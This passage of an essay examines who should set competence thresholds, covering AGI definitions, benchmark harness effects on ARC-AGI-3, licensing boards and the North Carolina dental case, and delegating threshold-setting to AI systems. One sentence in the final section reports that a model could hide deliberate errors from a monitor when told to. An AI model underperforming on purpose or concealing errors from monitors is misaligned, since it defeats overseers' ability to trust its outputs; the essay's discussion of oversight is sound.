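The rows show uneven abilities that a single verdict would hide. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for remembering what it learned from one week to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can therefore mislead: a system that scored 90 per cent overall but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

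Scores within a domain are mostly measurement, so two teams that gave GPT-5 the same mathematics problems should get similar results. The overall score also depends on how the domains are weighted, which is a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth. If they had given double weight to knowledge, literacy and mathematics, GPT-5 would have scored about 66 per cent. With double weight on the three memory domains, it would have scored 50 per cent. If the overall score were simply the score in the weakest domain, it would have been zero.

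The reference person is also a choice. Using an average adult would make the threshold easier to reach, and using the best specialist in each field would make it much harder. The choice of domains is better supported, because psychologists developed the theory long before anyone could use it to support a position on AI. But they based it on differences between people, so a list that covers human minds well may omit abilities that matter in a machine, such as keeping to a goal for a month. The list also excludes physical skills, which many valuable jobs require.

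Hendrycks's scale would have given Microsoft and OpenAI a more precise standard to argue about than their own definition of AGI. They would still have had to agree that Microsoft's rights should end at a score of 100 per cent, and no psychological theory is relevant to that decision.

### Two scores for the same model

In September 2026, five months after the companies amended their agreement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrated the problem they had avoided. Astra, which OpenAI had just designated Critical for cyberattacks, took ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The test puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the environments. When the benchmark came out in March, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent.

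Astra scored 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness that let Astra use features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the information available to it as it works. ARC Prize reports both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and treats the lower one as the figure for comparing models.

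OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web replied in the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Both descriptions are defensible. A customer buys the model together with OpenAI's tools, so the higher score may be the better guide to what the product can do. A researcher comparing Astra with a rival should use the lower score, since the rival did not get the same help. Secker's case of Mr W., who managed his estate with help, raises the same question about people.

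If the contract had defined AGI as a score of 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI could have declared AGI based on one result, and Microsoft could have rejected the declaration based on the other. The lawyers could have prevented this by naming the harness in advance, but in 2019 the benchmark did not exist and they could not have known that the harness would matter.

ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, which was consistent with its past conduct. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and 87.5 per cent when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computation. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, said then that passing it did not amount to achieving AGI. He thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Developers can't meet that standard by preparing for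 one particular test, but somebody has to keep looking for such tasks and decide when to give up.

AGI is a claim about breadth, so a test of one kind of ability can more easily count against that claim than establish it. The benchmark's designers may therefore have a good reason not to treat a passing score as proof of AGI, though a reader could suspect them of moving the line whenever a model reaches it. A system that can't learn a simple game that anyone can learn lacks something general, but a system that learns the game may still be unable to remember a colleague's instructions from last month. Even a failure should be interpreted carefully, because a model that failed on the standard harness might have succeeded with better support, as Astra often did.

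Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, disputed that Astra was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). Under the October 2025 agreement, a panel might have had to decide whether it was, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have depended on the decision. By September 2026, the payments would continue either way.

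## Are thresholds discovered or decided, and who has the right to set them

The reported $100 billion test for AGI was a decision, since two companies agreed on it and later dropped it. Other thresholds look more like discoveries. A doctor who finds that a patient lacks capacity, or an examiner who fails a learner driver, believes she is reporting a fact about that person. Critics sometimes reply that competence is "socially constructed", but only some meanings of that phrase contradict the doctor's belief.

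### What "constructed" can mean

Haslanger (2017) notes in *The Sex/Gender Distinction and the Social Construction of Reality* that people broadly accept that gender is socially constructed, although what they mean by this is often unclear. What people mean by competence is often unclear too.

Suppose riders must be at least 120 centimetres tall to go on a fairground ride, and an attendant turns away a girl who is 118. Someone who calls this threshold constructed might mean that society made the girl's height, that the owner chose the number 120, or that the attendant gave her the status of someone who may not ride. Society did not make her height, since she would be 118 centimetres tall even if nobody had built the ride. But the owner did choose 120, perhaps after an engineer told him how tall a child must be for the safety bar to hold her, and the attendant did settle her status.

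Someone can accept that people choose the threshold and grant the status of competence without accepting that they create the ability. When a medical exam committee changes its pass mark, the candidates' knowledge of medicine stays the same.

Society may also have helped to produce the ability, but that needs separate evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Metaphysics* (2007) distinguishes between social causes and social constitution. Some feminists argue, for example, that norms about food and exercise are a social cause of part of the average height difference between men and women. Constitution is a stronger relation. Being a landlord consists of standing in a certain relation to tenants and property. A few skills depend on society in this way, because nobody could be good at drafting leases in a country without private property. A driving school may have taught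 someone to notice a cyclist in the rain, which would make it a social cause of the skill, but the skill doesn't consist of anybody's rules.

Secker's dissertation, *Medico-Legal Jurisdiction Over Human Decision-Making*, makes two of these claims about patients. That competence involves meeting a standard is hard to deny, but whether social factors made a particular person incompetent depends on what actually happened to her. (Wikler's argument about leases concerns the cut, since plainer leases would lower it without changing anybody's mind.)

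The philosopher Ian Hacking, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, suggested that people call something constructed to make the point that it "is not determined by the nature of things; it is not inevitable". The number on the fairground sign wasn't inevitable, and 122 might have worked as well, but children would have fallen out if the owner had chosen 60.

The Icelandic philosopher Ásta has a theory of how people confer statuses. *The Social Construction of Human Categories* (Tsou 2021), a review of her book, explains her example of a baseball umpire. The umpire tries to track a physical fact, whether the ball passed through the strike zone, but the pitch becomes a strike because he judges that it did. John Searle, her main opponent, thinks that the rules decide what counts as a strike and that an umpire can get it wrong. Ásta replies that the call gives the pitch its status in the game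 even if the umpire misjudged where the ball went.

A medical licence works much the same way. If a clerk's error passes a weak candidate, she is a licensed doctor until somebody takes the licence away, but she still doesn't know the right dose. This distinction between being licensed and being competent helps with Culver and Gert's complaint about two physicians who use the same model and reach opposite verdicts on one patient. Either verdict may change what the patient is allowed to do, but at least one of the physicians has misjudged him. Ásta's article, *The social construction of human kinds*, takes up the related challenge that social influence on how people think of a thing does not show that the thing itself is social.

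Ability and status can still affect each other over time. A patient whom a court finds unable to manage his money may lose the skill because he never practises it, while a newly licensed doctor gets better by treating patients. Similarly, AI developers may train their models to score well on a well-known test. But the assessor can be right or wrong about what the person or model can do on the day of the test.

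### Abilities that arrive in steps

The best case that some thresholds are discovered begins with abilities that people either have or lack. Most people who learn to ride a bicycle fall off for a few days and then stop, and hardly anyone stays half able to ride. An examiner could put the threshold anywhere between those who can ride and those who can't and still sort nearly everyone the same way, so it would hardly matter who set it. Physics has sharper thresholds, which nobody chose. In a lump of uranium, a chain reaction grows if each splitting atom splits more than one other on average, and dies out if it splits fewer than one.

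Some AI systems also seem to improve in steps. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on a kind of clock arithmetic. In some runs the network memorised its examples quickly but did badly on new problems for a long time, then became almost perfect at them. The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues listed many abilities that seemed to be missing from small language models and to emerge abruptly in larger ones.

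Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. Suppose a model has to add two numbers whose sum has ten digits, and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole sum right about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10). If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily to 80 and then 95 per cent, its score will rise to about 11 and then 60 per cent. Someone who saw only the scores might think the model had suddenly learned to add.

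This weakens the evidence that ability improves in sudden jumps, but a jump in the score can still matter. An attack on a hospital's computers that needs ten correct moves will fail if the model gets only nine right. The danger may rise steeply even though the skill improves smoothly, which gives a standard-setter a good reason to put the threshold near the point where the steep rise begins. How near depends on how much risk people should accept.

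### Equal above a minimum

A status can also rest on a real property that everyone above some minimum has equally. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called this a range property. For example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are closer to the centre.

Rawls used the idea to explain why people with unequal abilities have equal rights. Floris (2023) explains in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* that, for Rawls, a moral person is someone with enough capacity to form a conception of a good life and enough sense of justice. People have these capacities to different degrees, but their rights do not vary "provided the minimum for moral personality is satisfied". A judge and a man who finds most moral questions baffling can both meet that minimum.

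One objection is that differences in capacity above the threshold are just as real as being above it. If the capacities matter so much, it is unclear why having more of them shouldn't bring more rights. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, answers that respecting people involves not acting on assessments of their basic capacities as agents once they are above the minimum. A polling official who has confirmed that a woman may vote would insult her by asking whether she understood the budget. *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect* calls this refusal to act on such assessments "evaluative abstinence".

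This would be absurd if taken too far, because people have to judge one another's abilities every day. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) replies to Christopher Nathan, who had raised this objection. In one version of Carter's account, only the state must not look closely at its citizens. In the other, individuals must not do so either, but only when it means judging basic capacities, while the state must also ignore some less basic ones. A private clinic could compare two surgeons' skill under either version.

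Carter gives a good reason to stop assessing people's agency once they are above the minimum, but that reason doesn't settle where the minimum should be. Somebody must first decide how much agency is enough and then check the people who may fall short. Most adults are so obviously above the minimum that nobody needs to check. But the dispute over Hansel, who refused to let his doctors amputate his toe, is entirely about whether he is above it.

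The argument also applies poorly to licences. A licensing board may have practical reasons to report only a pass or a fail, but a surgeon has no right to have others ignore how well she operates. An inspector has even less reason to stop examining an AI model because it has passed once.

### Near-identical candidates

Suppose a medical exam has 200 questions and measures competence perfectly. Everyone agrees that a candidate who answers 180 correctly is fit to practise. One question surely can't make the difference between a fit doctor and an unfit one, so a candidate with 179 is also fit, and so is one with 178. After 120 of these steps, we reach the false conclusion that a candidate with 60 correct answers is fit to practise.

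Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap. "Competent" is vague in the same way, with clear cases at both ends and no obvious boundary between them. A more accurate exam wouldn't help, since the example already assumes a perfect one.

Timothy Williamson, a British philosopher, thinks vague words have exact boundaries, which depend on how people use the words, but that nobody can know where those boundaries are. Kit Fine proposed in 1975 that we consider every reasonable way of making a vague word precise. A candidate is definitely competent if she counts as competent under all of them, and neither definitely competent nor definitely incompetent if she counts as competent under only some. The two views disagree about whether an exact boundary exists, but neither gives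 an examining board a way to find one.

The board can still give reasons for where it sets the pass mark. Suppose its experts agree that everyone who scores 140 or more is fit and everyone who scores 110 or less is not. Any pass mark from 111 to 140 respects both judgements. If the board chooses 125, Rosa passes with 125 and Sam fails with 124. The board can explain to Sam why the mark isn't 90 or 180, but not why it isn't 124. It can only say that it had to stop somewhere, and that lowering the mark for him would give the candidate with 123 the same complaint. So Glass is right that the exact number is arbitrary, but the experts' judgements still limit the choice to between 111 and 140.

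Within the range, the board may properly consider other things, such as a shortage of doctors or the harm each kind of error would do. It should choose before the exam, because picking 125 after seeing Sam's paper would be much worse than picking it arbitrarily. It can also soften the result by letting Sam retake the exam soon or work under supervision. The ends of the range are a little vague, so the experts should allow for some doubt there too.

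More research can narrow the range. For example, the board could follow doctors who passed with scores of 125 to 140 and see how their patients do. Someone still has to choose a threshold within the range that remains, and several groups think they should be the ones to choose it.

### How professions claim control of work

Professionals have the best claim to say where the range lies, because they know the work and have seen people fail at it. But professions also want to control the work, and it can be hard to separate their knowledge from that interest. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott called a profession's control over a kind of work its "jurisdiction" and argued that professions constantly compete for it. They make their claims before legislators and courts, before the public, and in the workplace, where the boundaries are usually much looser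 than the law suggests.

Abbott argues that professions compete mainly through abstract knowledge, which lets them redefine a problem as one their members are trained to solve. People in the United States once took their private troubles mostly to the clergy. Neurologists and then psychiatrists redescribed many of these troubles as illnesses, and other therapists later took over much of the work. New technology starts similar contests by creating tasks that nobody controls yet. When Utah's medical board complained that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, it was claiming jurisdiction as well as making a point about safety.

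Abbott explains how professions win control, but not whether they should have it. The Utah board may be right about what a careful renewal involves, but its members belong to the profession that would lose the work, so someone else needs to check their reasons.

### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

The US Supreme Court took up the question of who should check in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). The board licenses the state's dentists. Under state law, dentists elected six practising dentists to its eight seats, dental hygienists elected one hygienist, and the governor appointed one consumer. No public official could remove the elected members.

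Dentists in the state started whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 other people were offering the service more cheaply, and dentists began to complain to the board. Most were concerned about the low prices, and few mentioned any danger to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, and its hygienist and consumer members took no part. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in those years had earned substantial fees from whitening.

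The law reserved dentistry for dentists but left unclear whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry. The board decided that it did and, starting in 2006, sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop, often warning them that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls, suggesting that they consider expelling whitening kiosks. The dentists' competitors left the market. If the board had made a formal rule instead of sending letters, a commission appointed by the legislature would have reviewed it.

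In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board. The FTC rejected the board's argument about public safety, citing extensive evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board also argued that it was part of the state. Since 1943, federal competition law has let states restrict competition when they act as sovereign governments.

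The Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a board controlled by people active in the market has such immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be active in the same market, must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, and must be able to veto or change it. The state must also use its power, because the "mere potential" for supervision is not enough. North Carolina had not supervised the letters, and its officials may not have known about them.

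The Court said that professional standards can blend with private motives in ways that even the people involved find hard to notice. A dentist who honestly believed that whitening was dangerous would also have made money from that belief. The Court did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. He argued that the legislature had created the board and given it public duties, so it was a state agency and competition law did not apply to it. States had been putting practitioners on such boards since before Congress passed the main competition law in 1890. The 1943 case concerned a raisin price-support programme that needed the approval of most of the growers who benefited from it. Alito agreed that a board of accountants would be less tempted to favour dentists, but said that it would also know little about dentistry.

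He also thought the new test would be hard to apply. The majority had not said how many members make a "controlling number", or whether a dentist who stops practising during her term is still active in the market. FTC staff answered some of these questions in guidance later that year. For example, they said that a member who only suspends her practice to serve on the board still counts as active.

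Alito had a strong argument about precedent, but the majority seems right about the danger. The ruling also left experts a large role. North Carolina could keep its dentists on the board and have an official review their decisions, and its legislature could still have passed a law reserving whitening for dentists.

### Companies that judge their own products

The ruling does not apply directly to an AI company that sets safety thresholds for its own models, because the company isn't using state power or asking for immunity from competition law. The dentists gained by setting a strict standard for other people, whereas a developer gains from a lenient standard for itself. So although more competition was a good remedy for expensive tooth whitening, it might make a developer's standards worse.

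The Court's reasoning applies to AI developers much better than its rule does. Wanting a developer's decisions reviewed doesn't require showing that the developer is dishonest, and the Court's requirements are a useful test of the reviewers. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework is reviewing procedure, not substance. The UK's AI Security Institute looks at substance when it tests a model, but it could not veto the release of Astra. The European Commission has power over developers and sells no AI models, so it comes closest to meeting the requirements, provided that it examines the substance of developers' decisions.

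A developer may hold back its own model whenever it likes, so it has the right to set itself a stricter threshold than the law requires. Its knowledge of the model is also a good reason to let it run the tests and write the first draft of the standard, but not to let it decide how much risk other people should bear.

If developers agreed on thresholds together, as OpenAI has proposed, the dental case would be more directly relevant. Suppose the three largest companies agreed not to sell services to anyone whose models had not undergone a $50 million safety test. The agreement might prevent a disaster, but it would also keep out small competitors. To claim the immunity that the dentists wanted, the companies would need a state to clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise it. Congress could also pass a law allowing federal officials to approve such an agreement. Either way, a public body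 would have to take responsibility for the threshold.

### Elected governments and the people affected

The Supreme Court had earlier excused towns from the requirement of active supervision, because voters can remove a town's leaders and a town governs so many activities that it has little reason to favour one trade. These are also good reasons to let elected governments choose how to weigh false passes against false fails. The facts alone can't settle that choice, and people who lose out from it have more reason to accept it if they can vote against whoever made it.

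Elected governments often lack the knowledge to set thresholds well, and they can be slow to correct a threshold once it is law. They also answer to voters, who may not be the people most affected. Ten-year-olds can't vote on the age of criminal responsibility, and a Kenyan hospital has no say in how California regulates a model that could attack its computers. An elected House of Commons helped to pass the Lunacy Act 1890, which applied a status test to detained patients.

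One alternative is to let the people affected decide. They know things that officials and experts miss, such as what an elderly woman does when her pharmacy won't refill a prescription. But they often disagree. In Utah, a patient with no regular doctor might want a lenient standard for AI prescription renewals, while one harmed by a bad renewal might want a strict one. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, pointed out in 2007 that it is also hard to say who is affected before the decision is made. A strict standard for driverless taxis affects people who would have used them, a lenient one affects the pedestrians they hit, and nobody can identify most of either group in advance.

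It therefore seems better to guarantee affected people a hearing and a right to challenge the result than to give any one group of them a veto. A seat on a board isn't enough by itself. North Carolina's dental board had a consumer member, but the dentists ran the investigation without that member.

### What a licence certifies when AI does much of the work

Whoever sets a profession's standards now has to ask what those standards are for. The opinion article *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026), by a computing researcher, argues that institutions used to treat competent-looking work as a sign of competence, but that this sign is no longer reliable because AI systems can produce such work for almost nothing. The law still requires a licensed person to sign a prescription or an engineering plan, but licensing rules do not define what the signature means when a model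 supplied much of the judgement behind it.

Suppose a lawyer spends ten minutes reading a contract review written by a model, then signs it. Her licence might mean that she could have written the review herself, that she can catch the model's mistakes, or that she will compensate the client if the advice is wrong. A traditional bar exam mainly tests whether she could do the work herself. Examiners could test whether she can catch mistakes by giving her twenty model-written reviews, some with planted errors, and counting the errors she misses and the sound advice she rejects.

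Skills may also fade with disuse. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI system to help, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to the system at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. But the fall is a reason not to assume that someone who passed an exam ten years ago can still do the work alone.

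Lovén suggests narrower credentials for particular ways of working with AI. Pilots similarly need a type rating for each type of large aircraft they fly, as well as a general licence. Narrower credentials would fit the uneven abilities of AI systems. But an aircraft type stays in service for decades, while developers replace AI models within months, so these credentials would have the same problem with updates as a licence for clinical AI.

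Lovén also suggests a credential that makes its holder strictly liable for any AI output she signs. Clients would know whom to sue, and the lawyer would have a reason to read more carefully. But if her firm expected her to sign sixty reviews a day, this would be unfair, because she would take the blame for a system she barely controls. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. In that case, the firm, and perhaps the developer, should share the liability.

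Lovén's broader claim that judgement is no longer scarce goes further than the evidence, since the article presents no data. Judgement that only looks competent is a poor substitute for competent judgement. If it becomes common, people who can tell the two apart will be more valuable, and a licence that tested for that ability would be more useful than the present one.

### AI systems that set thresholds

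AI systems could also help decide where to set a threshold. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law. Congress creates expert agencies because it lacks the knowledge to write detailed rules on subjects such as air pollution, but it then has to control agencies that know more than it does and may drift from their purpose. Caputo thinks people will have the same problem with AI systems that help govern AI.

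One of Caputo's examples is the threshold at which a company should give a model a full safety evaluation. An AI system might choose this threshold well, since the choice requires combining a lot of evidence about the model and the outside world. Caputo would allow an AI system to make the choice under conditions borrowed from the rules for agencies.

Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and a company that lets an AI system set a threshold would have to do the same. Suppose the company says that missing a dangerous model is five times as bad as running an unnecessary evaluation. With good data, the system can then calculate the best threshold, as the regulator did in the example of 1,000 AI systems. If the company only asks for a "safe" threshold, the system will have to decide how much worse one error is than the other, a value judgement that was supposed to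 be left to people.

The system would also have to give reasons. American courts often can't tell whether an agency's rule is scientifically right, but they can check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not ones it made up later. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to inspect an AI system's reasoning more fully than a court can inspect an official's. That may be too optimistic for now, since Astra could hide most of its deliberate errors from a monitor when told to. A company could also check the reasons by changing a piece of evidence that the system called decisive and seeing whether its threshold moves.

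The public could comment before the threshold took effect, and the system would have to answer their comments. It could read every one, which few officials manage. But people could use AI to send millions of comments. Even before chatbots were common, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake.

Caputo suggests that an accountable person may still need to accept or reject the final proposal. This protects the public only if the person does more than sign it. Under the Supreme Court's test for the dental board, a supervisor has to review the substance of a proposal and be willing to change it. A manager who approved 200 proposed thresholds in a year without changing any would probably fail that test.

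Some decisions might be too important to delegate in this way. Caputo's examples include critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, which he thinks people may need to design themselves or with AI under close instruction. The distinction is sensible. If an AI system sets the threshold for further testing in the wrong place, the company can find out by fully evaluating a few models below it, but no test can show that society has accepted too much risk of an epidemic.

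The system should not decide how far its own authority extends, either. The dental board went wrong partly by deciding for itself that dentistry included whitening. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws, which Caputo attributes to concern about too much autonomy with too little oversight. An AI system assigned to set thresholds for biological risk should therefore ask someone whether its assignment includes diseases of wheat.

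The hardest case is a model that sets the threshold for itself or its successors. The model may have no stake in the result, but the developer that trained it does. A rival's model would bring in the rival's interests instead, and the two models might share blind spots because their developers trained them on much of the same text. A company could ask several models and several people to propose a threshold without seeing one another's answers, as judges do in the first round of an Angoff panel. If the answers differed widely, the company would have good reason to leave the decision to people.
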